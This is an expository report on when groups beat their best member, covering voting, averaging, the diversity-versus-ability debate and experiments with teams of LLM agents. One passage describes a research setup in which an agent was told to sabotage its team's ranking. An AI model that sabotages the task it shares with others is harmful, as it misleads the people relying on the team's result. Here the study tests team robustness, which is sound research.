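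Bates and Gupta's result has the same limit. If they are right that IQ explains most of the differences between groups, a group of three clever people will usually beat a group of three less clever people, but we still wouldn't know whether adding a fourth person helps. Woolley and colleagues came close to a direct comparison when they gave their architectural design problem to 63 people working alone as well as to groups. But they reported only how well intelligence predicted success in each case, not whether the groups produced better designs.

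## When does a group of problem-solvers beat its best member?

To find out whether pooling helps, we have to compare a group with its own members. A group shows *strong synergy* if it does better than its best member. This is a stricter standard than beating the average member, which the best member could do alone.

A group can miss this standard even if its members know a lot between them. Ben and Cara, who took the ten-question test described earlier, knew five answers each and all ten together. But they score 10 only if they use Ben's answers on the questions he knew and Cara's on the rest. If they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, they can expect to score about 5, no better than either would do alone.

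### How the task combines people's work

In his book *Group Process and Productivity*, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks partly by how they combine the members' contributions. In an *additive* task, such as shovelling snow, the contributions add up. In a *disjunctive* task, such as solving a riddle, the best performance decides the result. In a *conjunctive* task, the weakest performance decides it, as when climbers roped together can go no faster than the slowest.

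The table shows what three people could achieve at best. In the first row, they can clear 8, 6 and 5 square metres of snow a minute. In the other two rows, their chances of success are 80%, 60% and 50%, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Task | Best member alone | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8 square metres a minute | 19 square metres a minute |
| Disjunctive: one success is enough | 80% | 96% |
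| Conjunctive: everyone must succeed | 80% | 24% |

Real groups usually do worse than this because of what Steiner called *process losses*. People get in each other's way, or try less hard when others can do the work.

A group can't beat its best member on a conjunctive task, and each new member makes failure more likely. A group nearly always beats its best member on an additive task, but only by doing more of the same work. Disjunctive tasks are therefore the best test of whether a group can solve harder problems than its best member can.

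Many long problems are of both kinds. A proof with ten steps fails if any step is wrong, so a mathematician who gets each step right 90% of the time completes it only 35% of the time. If two mathematicians attempt every step independently and can always tell whether an attempt is right, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole proof about 90% of the time.

### Coverage and verification

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

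coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Fifty attempts with a 5% chance of success each have a coverage of 92%, which is the chance that at least one is right. On average, though, only two or three of the 50 answers are right, so an answer picked at random still has only a 5% chance of being right. A verifier is needed to identify the right ones.

Even a fairly good verifier may not be enough when right answers are rare. Suppose a checking program accepts every right answer, but also 5% of the wrong ones. From the 50 attempts, it will accept on average 2.5 right answers and about 2.4 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 51% of the time. Making more attempts doesn't improve this percentage, because the number of accepted wrong answers grows in proportion to the number of right ones. With 5,000 attempts, coverage is practically 100%, but an accepted answer is still right only about 51% of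 the time.

The formula also requires p to be the chance of success on one particular problem, and an average over many problems can be misleading. A model that scores 5% on a test of 100 problems might have a 5% chance on each, in which case 50 attempts at each problem will solve about 92 of them. Or it might solve the same five problems every time and never the others, in which case 50 attempts will still solve only five.

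### Voting without a verifier

If nobody can check the answers, the group can vote. The French mathematician Condorcet analysed this method in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two options, and each independently picks the right one with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m), summed over m from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here m is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n.

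| Chance that one voter is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Majority voting turns judges' modest tendency to be right or wrong into a strong one for the group. If 11 independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time, even though at least one voter is right 99.6% of the time.

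With more than two options, the right answer can win a vote even if most voters are wrong. If 30% of the answers to an arithmetic problem are right and the rest are scattered over dozens of numbers, the right number will probably still be the most common. But if the wrong answers all result from the same mistake, the wrong number will probably get the most votes.

The voters in the table are all equally good, so any improvement puts the group ahead of its best member. A group with one expert can do worse than the expert alone. Suppose one voter has a 90% chance of being right and ten others each have a 60% chance. If all 11 votes count equally, the majority is right 81% of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide.

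The group can do slightly better than the expert if it weights the votes. The best weight for a voter is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. This gives the expert about 5.4 times as much weight as each of the other ten voters. The group is then right 90.6% of the time, which is less than one percentage point better than the expert alone, and it must know each voter's accuracy to set the weights.

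People can sometimes estimate these weights themselves. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*, pairs who tell each other how confident they are do better than individuals at judging which of two faint patterns has more contrast.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voters often read the same newspapers, and copies of a model have the same weights, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. We can calculate the effect most easily for numerical estimates, such as forecasts of what a bridge will cost. Suppose n estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If we average them, the variance of the error, as a fraction of the variance for a single estimate, is

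r + (1 − r)/n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but r remains. The next table shows how many independent estimates would be as good as the average.

| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 2 |

If the errors of a crowd's members have a correlation of 0.5, the crowd's average estimate is no more accurate than the average of two independent estimates, even if the crowd has a million members. Replacing some members with people who make different mistakes would improve accuracy far more than adding another million of the same kind.

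The Psychonomic Society notes that the average of several estimates by even one person can be better than that person's best single estimate. This is possible only if the person's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Averaging does not remove a bias that affects every estimate equally, such as always forgetting the cost of land.

As with voting, an equally weighted average can be less accurate than the best member's estimate. If two people make independent errors and one has four times the error variance of the other, the variance of their average is (1 + 4)/4, or 1.25, times that of the better person's estimate. Giving the better person's estimate 80% of the weight reduces this to 0.8 times.

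### Groups of people on puzzles with provable answers

Coverage is a demanding test for human groups. The best result from five people working separately on a puzzle already includes whatever can be gained from making five attempts, so a group of five that does better must have gained something from working together.

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, used this comparison. Each puzzle had a secret code that matched the letters A to J to the numbers 0 to 9 in one of 3,628,800 possible ways. In each trial, the solvers proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and learned the answer in letters, such as DG. They then guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. The answer DG shows that D is 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17.

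Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Pairs performed at the same level as two separate people, according to Scientific American. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and the researchers concluded that groups of three would use people more efficiently, the British Psychological Society reports.

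Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found much the same with cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which letters stand for digits in a sum. Groups of three reasoned better than pairs and individuals, and also beat the best of three people working separately.

These experiments are good evidence that a group can do more than its members could do separately. But the puzzles were unusually favourable to groups, because a member who works out that D is 1 can prove it to the others in one sentence. The group never has to vote or guess who the expert is. A committee choosing a marketing strategy has no such proof, so we can't assume it would do as well. Groups of more than three people also did no better than groups of three, so we can't assume that a larger group is more intelligent.

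Groups can also gain from discussing estimates, though the effect seems modest. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which half the groups were asked to share their initial guesses and the other half to break the question into smaller estimates and calculate the answer from those. The second method reduced errors by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who used it alone did not get the same benefit, so the method by itself doesn't explain the improvement.

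### Does diversity beat ability?

A group may also find an answer that none of its members could find alone, however many times they tried. For example, two people are looking for the highest point on a line, starting from position 0, where the height is 40. Ann can jump exactly 3 places forward and Ben exactly 5, and each jumps only if the new point is higher. The heights at the other points they can reach are as follows.

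| Position | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 20 |

Ann jumps to position 3 and gets stuck, because position 6 is lower. Ben jumps to 5 and gets stuck, because 10 is lower. But if Ben continues from where Ann stopped, he reaches position 8, which has a height of 100. Neither can reach position 8 alone, so coverage from separate attempts would be zero. Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this kind of combination *superadditivity* and attributes the benefits of diverse problem-solving teams to it rather than to holding a varied portfolio of solutions.

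Hong and Page turned this idea into a simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each solver searched for higher points using three different jump lengths from 1 to 12, tried in a fixed order, which allows 1,320 different solvers. A group worked as a relay, with each member starting where the last one stopped, until nobody could find a higher point.

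The nine solvers with the best individual scores reached an average height of 92.53 as a group. Nine solvers chosen at random reached 94.82, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers did worse because they were too similar. On one landscape, for instance, all nine used jumps of 4 and 12, so when one got stuck, the others often had nothing new to try.

Hong and Page also published a theorem, which Page's later book called "Diversity Trumps Ability". It makes these assumptions:

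- Every solver fails from some starting points.
- Wherever the group is stuck short of the best answer, some solver can improve on its position.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- Several copies of a solver do no better than one copy.

On these assumptions, a large enough random group will eventually beat an equally large group of the best solvers from a sufficiently large pool.

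In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied that the theorem is almost a restatement of its assumptions. She explains the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will very probably include all six, and the six together always find the best answer. In 10,000 rolls, the best solver will come up far more than 50 times, so the "best fifty" are 50 copies of that solver, which sometimes fails. The random fifty therefore do better. The theorem doesn't apply to Page's example of choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants, because an employer can't hire the same applicant more than once. Thompson also found that the theorem as first stated was false without the added condition that no two points have the same height.

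Thompson remarks that algorithms, unlike people, can be exact copies of each other, and that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies of the same model don't always produce the same output.

Thompson's other objection was that the random groups in the simulation won because they were random, not because they were diverse. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two solvers' jumps position by position. Groups that Thompson built to have the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than the median random group. But the measure is poor because it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both solvers make the same three jumps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups, without random selection, that covered as many different jump lengths as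 possible, and these groups clearly beat the random ones. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, also defends diversity as the explanation.

Thompson seems to be wrong about randomness but right that the theorem has little content. Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) is much harsher on her, calling her criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, though it acknowledges some value in her discussion of randomization. Even if the theorem is valid, its assumptions are so strong that an employer or an AI developer can't use it to decide whom to put in a team.

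The simulation's result doesn't hold in general either. Heights on a random landscape follow no pattern, so a solver that does well on one landscape has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues say the "best" solvers there are just the luckiest. They made the landscapes smoother by assigning random heights to only some points and connecting them with straight lines. Good solvers then did well on new landscapes too, as we would expect of experts. Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, the group of best solvers won by a small margin.

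The result changed again when solvers could choose from a wider range of jumps. With random points about eight places apart, random groups lost if the longest jump was 12 but won if it was 24. Increasing the group size also favoured random solvers over the best ones. So whether diversity or ability matters more depends on the problem and on how many methods are available.

Other critics go further. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make what it describes as a fairer comparison and derives an opposite theorem, "Ability trumps diversity". *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that we can't reliably determine when from Hong and Page's models.

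All of these simulations also have a perfect verifier. Every solver sees the true height of each point it tries, so nobody persuades the group to move to a worse one. A diverse team of people or AI models usually has to judge its members' suggestions without such a verifier, and diversity may make that harder if members struggle to follow each other's reasoning.

### What can copies of one model add?

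People in a group differ without anyone planning it, but an AI developer may have only copies of one model and must make them behave differently, for example by giving them different prompts. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when combining the copies' outputs achieves something that no single prompt could.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan describe an output as a list of amounts, such as the share of papers on each topic in a reading list. The developer faces two limits. The model may be unable to produce some combinations of topics, and the developer may be able to ask only for broad subjects when the goal is a precise balance of narrow ones. The researchers prove that, in their framework, combining outputs can get around these limits only through one or more of three mechanisms.

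*Feasibility expansion* means combining a model's outputs to get a result that the model can't produce from a single prompt. Suppose a model can't list useful papers without adding irrelevant ones. One prompt gives useful papers plus irrelevant biology papers, and another gives the same useful papers plus irrelevant history papers. Keeping only the papers on both lists removes the irrelevant ones.

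In the experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for papers on blockchain, a topic that overlaps with cryptography and distributed systems. In one prompt they asked for papers on blockchain or cryptography but not distributed systems, and in the other for papers on blockchain or distributed systems but not cryptography. Of the papers on both lists, about 67% were about blockchain, 22% were about distributed systems and none were about cryptography. The closest result from any single prompt had the same share of papers on blockchain but 39% on distributed systems.

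*Support expansion* means combining outputs that each cover a few things into one that covers more. The researchers wanted papers on both complexity theory, a branch of computer science, and macroeconomics, but restricted the prompts to the broad subjects "computer science theory" and "economics". In their theory, asking for both subjects at once can push a model towards a topic that belongs to both, such as auction design, so they asked for each subject separately and joined the lists. The combined list was 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, whereas the closest single prompt gave 74% complexity theory and no macroeconomics.

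*Binding set contraction* is the least obvious of the three. The model can produce exactly what the developer wants, but the developer has no prompt for it. The developer can get it as a by-product if the model can't produce certain other things without it. The developer asks for one of those things, then for another, and keeps what the two outputs have in common. A constraint is *binding* when an output is right at its limit. Here, the amount of by-product limits how much unwanted material an output can contain. Both original outputs are at that limit, and the combined output is below it.

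To illustrate this mechanism, the researchers sought a list of papers on deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, using prompts that could mention only language processing and computer vision. One prompt asked for language processing without vision, and the other asked for vision without language processing. The papers that appeared on both lists were 87% deep learning, with none from the other four topics the researchers measured. The closest single prompt gave 83% deep learning and 11% older language-processing methods.

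Feasibility expansion always gives the developer something new for at least some restrictions on prompts. The other two mechanisms need stronger conditions, which Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also derive. As a result, keeping only what several outputs have in common adds nothing if the model has no limits on what it can produce. Joining outputs can still help then, because the developer may be unable to ask for everything in one prompt.

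The experiments show that the mechanisms can occur in real models, but the gains depended partly on artificial restrictions. A single prompt that was allowed to name both complexity theory and macroeconomics produced a nearly equal mix without any combining. A language model classified the papers by title, so the percentages measure what the lists appear to be about, and nobody checked the papers' quality. Repeated tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 supported all three mechanisms in almost every variation.

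The theory assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, so it leaves out the gain in coverage from random variation between repeated attempts. It also assumes that the limits on outputs and prompts follow simple linear rules, that the developer can't give the copies different tools or further training, and that each copy works alone. In Laughlin's experiments, by contrast, group members could hear one another's ideas before choosing the next equation.

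## Do groups of AI models beat single models in experiments?

In the experiments on reading lists, the copies of GPT-4o-mini never received one another's output. In a *multi-agent system*, several running instances of one or more models read one another's output while they work on a task. In principle, they can correct one another's mistakes and build on one another's ideas, as the people in Laughlin's groups did. Researchers call an instance an *agent* if it works in a loop, choosing a step such as a web search, reading the result and choosing the next step.

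Teams of agents often do better than a single agent, but they also tend to use much more computing. A single agent might have done just as well with the same amount, so a comparison is hard to interpret unless we know how much computing the experimenters allowed each side.

### A large gain at a higher cost

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a service that uses the company's Claude models to answer research questions. A lead agent makes a plan, creates several other agents to search for information in parallel, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's own research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. If the single agent had scored 40 points, for example, the team would have scored about 76.

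One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split the job among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. The company concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

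The 90.2% therefore combines the effects of teamwork and of using more tokens, and Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent would have done with four times the tokens. The single agent might not have been able to use them, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Each worker in a team has its own window and passes on only its most important findings, so the team can read far more than one agent can. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Teams are therefore a good choice for broad searches, but Anthropic says most programming tasks suit them less well because fewer steps can run in parallel.

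### Teams and single agents with similar budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions, and tried to give them the same amount of computing. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an *independent* team, the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
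- In a *centralized* team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralized* team, all the agents exchange messages and debate the answer.
- In a *hybrid* team, a lead agent hands out the work, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The researchers ran these five arrangements with nine models on four benchmarks and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The last two columns below show the relative difference between a team's average success rate and the single agent's.

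| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
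| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but individual results included large gains and large losses. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. The lead agent then combined their independent reports. On Finance Agent, this division of work raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

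The Minecraft tasks had no such parts. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used up its budget on messages between agents.

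Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their results. It suggests that extra agents start to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain while the overhead of exchanging messages stays the same. On the two software benchmarks, this rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of AI model and benchmark.

But the table fits the rule only loosely. Decentralized teams gained a little on Workbench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and the best teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below it. The 45% figure also comes from dividing the estimated effect of the number of agents by another estimated effect, and the effect of the number of agents is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, the evidence that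 extra agents help less at higher success rates was no longer statistically significant. The ceiling is plausible as a rule of thumb, but its exact position is very uncertain.

Central checking seems to help, since a lead agent can catch some mistakes before they reach the final answer. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the agents' records, and not counts of wrong answers. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

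The statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in the held-back test results (R² = 0.373). A simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full version picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice, but it can't reliably predict success rates on a new benchmark.

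The budgets were probably less equal than they appear. Kim and colleagues say they matched the number of reasoning tokens, but also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralized teams. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The teams' losses are therefore more convincing, while their gains may come partly from the extra tokens.

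### An argument that one agent is enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that under ideal conditions a team can't beat a single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of C. The *mutual information* I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces our uncertainty about Y. According to the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory,

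I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Processing a text can lose information about the answer to a question but can't add any. Suppose one agent reads a company's accounts and writes a summary, and a second agent answers a question using only the summary. If the summary omits an important footnote, the second agent can't recover it. A single agent with the full accounts can do at least as well, because it could write the same summary and then answer from it in the same way. Tran and Kiela use this argument to prove that the single agent's lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

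The proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it can read. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, so it doesn't cover a team whose members run programs or find new documents. And it deals only with information, leaving out the computation needed to use it. The number 10,403 contains all the information needed to find its two prime factors, but a model may still fail to find them. A message suggesting 101 would add no information in this sense, yet it would almost solve the problem. So the theorem doesn't show which arrangement works better for real models.

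Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts, such as where the mother of a film's director was born. They capped the number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model uses to reason before its final answer, and divided each team's cap among its members. In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In a debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other, and a third writes the final answer. The table shows average accuracy across the models and both sets of questions.

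| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Single agents did better than teams at medium token budgets. At 10,000 tokens, three of the five kinds of team came within one percentage point of the single agents, so the title of Tran and Kiela's paper is too strong for large budgets. Teams led at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the models barely reason with so few.

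Single agents often used far fewer thinking tokens than their cap allowed. With a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team, judging by the reasoning it displayed. The single agent still answered more of the 1,175 questions correctly, 389 compared with the team's 337. But the team got 72 questions right that the single agent got wrong. A perfect verifier choosing between their two answers would have gotten 461 right, or 39% compared with the single agent's 33%.

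The assumption of perfect reading mattered. When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in the text with random ones, the single agent did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team did better. Splitting the work into steps may help a model separate useful text from misleading text. But the single agent stayed ahead when the researchers instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

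### Does discussion beat a vote?

A single model can also use a larger budget by making several separate attempts and having a simple program choose among the answers by vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies to see how often teams beat this method. The nine include Tran and Kiela's study and a small part of Kim and colleagues' results, so the audit isn't fully independent of them.

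PACE lists six resources that a fair comparison should record:

- thinking tokens
- all tokens, including the messages that agents read
- money
- time
- the number of independent attempts
- the number of times the system uses outside tools, such as a program that tests code.

Experimenters can rarely make all six equal, so they should state in advance which ones they will match. They can credit a team with a gain only if it beats a single-model method that used at least as much of those resources. If a single-model method does at least as well as the team without using more, they can rule out a gain. For example, if a team scores 70% with 10,000 tokens and a single-model vote scores 72% with 5,000, the team has no advantage over the best single-model method. If the vote scores 68%, we can't tell, because it might have overtaken the team with another 5,000 tokens.

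Discussion between agents uses more tokens than the number of answers suggests. If five agents debate for three rounds, they write 15 answers. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the other four agents' latest answers, for a total of 40 readings. If prompts and answers are equally long, reading an answer uses half as many tokens as a full attempt, which involves reading the prompt and writing an answer. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 15 + 20 = 35 separate attempts.

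Many studies nevertheless compare a team with a *greedy pass*, in which one model answers once and always picks the most likely next token. Five of the nine studies also tested repeated sampling, which gives 318 cases with both comparisons. The team beat the greedy pass in 123 cases, but in 53 of those it did no better than repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 gains over the greedy pass were larger than chance could easily explain, so the other 38 may have been due to chance.

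The clearest example comes from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run of the model | 0.670 |
| Majority vote among five separate answers | 0.747 |
| Debate among five agents | 0.715 |

Debate scored about 4.5 percentage points higher than a single run, but a vote on the five debaters' first answers, given before any debate, scored about 3 points higher still and took less computation.

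A simple model from *PACE* explains how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose each round gives a wrong agent a chance a of becoming right and a right agent a chance b of becoming wrong. Average accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b)

If each round of discussion corrects 20% of a team's wrong answers and turns 10% of its right answers wrong, the team's accuracy moves toward about 67%. A team that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but a team that starts at 80% falls to 76%. If real agents behave like this, discussion should help least on tasks that single agents already do well. The proposed 45% ceiling is based on this pattern.

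Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1% with 13,982. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. But agreement among the copies was much less trustworthy after a debate. All five ended up with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

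Across the audit, teams scored on average 5.1 points below repeated sampling and 1.2 points below single agents with at least one matched resource. These averages don't describe multi-agent research in general, because the nine studies weren't a random sample and six were designed as sceptical checks of claims about teams. The case of the five debaters is better evidence than the averages, because the vote there necessarily used fewer resources.

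### When the agents have different information

A vote among copies is easier to beat when each agent knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a choice among four candidates. The evidence shared by all five agents favoured the wrong candidate, and the evidence for the right one was split among them. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote among five agents that didn't communicate.

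Communication helped, but random guessing would have scored 25%. When agents received messages from unrelated questions instead, they scored 24.8%, which suggests that the real discussion drew them towards the wrong candidate. A single agent that could read all the evidence scored 92.5% and used about one thirtieth as many tokens as the debate. If the evidence fits in one context window and nobody has to keep it secret, it is better to give it all to one agent.

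Teams could also gain from combining models that make different mistakes. In 13 tests of mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than similar teams using only the stronger model. Decentralized teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member.

### Why teams don't follow their experts

A mixed team can match its best member by adopting that member's answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied whether teams do this without assigned roles. Four agents answered separately, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. The researchers tested teams of different models on five benchmarks, with 100 problems from each. In some runs they named the agent best qualified for each problem.

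| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

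Teams that were told which model was their expert fell about 24% short of it on Humanity's Last Exam and 4% to 7% short on the other tests. Pappu and colleagues report shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% even when teams knew who the expert was, but those percentages compare teams without a named expert with the last column, where the expert can be a different model on every problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team without a named expert scored 28%, which is 41.1% less than the 47.5% in the last column.

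Strong synergy usually means beating the best single model. Without a named expert, teams scored at most two points below that model on four of the five benchmarks, too small a gap to mean much with 100 problems, and about ten points below it on MATH-500. With a named expert, they beat it on four of the five. But this comparison unfairly favors the teams, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the expert, and someone with a real question doesn't have those answers.

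The teams failed more clearly on tasks that psychologists devised for people. In one, a crew has crashed on the moon and must rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it NASA's reasoning about each item, and measured error as a ranking's distance from NASA's. The teams' error was 79% larger than the expert's when they weren't told who the expert was, and 82% larger when they were. On a similar task about a yacht fire, it was 56% and 59% larger. Failure to identify the expert was evidently not the main problem. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

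In the transcripts, the agents seem to compromise too readily. In one discussion, the expert argued against moving a portable heater up the ranking because the crew was on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams did worse when their members proposed more compromises and better when they deferred to the expert. The third task showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. Errors also grew as the researchers increased the team from two agents to four and eight.

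The same habit of averaging can protect a team from a saboteur. Suppose three agents rank an item 5th, a fourth ranks it 13th, and they settle on the average, which is 7th. The team is six places off if the fourth agent is an expert and 13th is right, but only two places off if the fourth agent is a saboteur and 5th is right. Pappu and colleagues tested this by giving one agent the worst possible ranking and telling it to sabotage the team, and the team's performance barely fell.

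They suspect that the compromises come from training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they didn't compare these models with versions that lack such training. Whatever the cause, a team that followed every confident member would also follow a confident saboteur, so better teams need a way to tell which confident members to trust.

### When one forecaster beats the crowd

Identifying an expert is harder when nobody can check the answers yet. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so no model could have learned the results in training. Each model made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of projects twice, once in each order.

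The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a 0.74 correlation with the actual results and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly. Combining several models' forecasts, or combining models with people, never did better than Gemini alone. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an equally weighted average was less accurate than its best member.

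But Csaszar and colleagues identified the best model only after seeing the results. With 30 projects, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value between about 0.5 and 0.87, and several other models scored above 0.60. Someone who had to choose a model beforehand might well have picked a different one, and a combined forecast avoids that choice. To show that relying on one model is better, researchers would have to select the model on one set of projects and compare it with the combined forecast on another.

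### Would newer models change the results?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5 in three sizes, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 |
| Tran and Kiela | Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
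| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (own experiments) | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B |
| Pappu and colleagues, ranking tasks | Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini |
| Pappu and colleagues, benchmarks | Various models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Csaszar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 |

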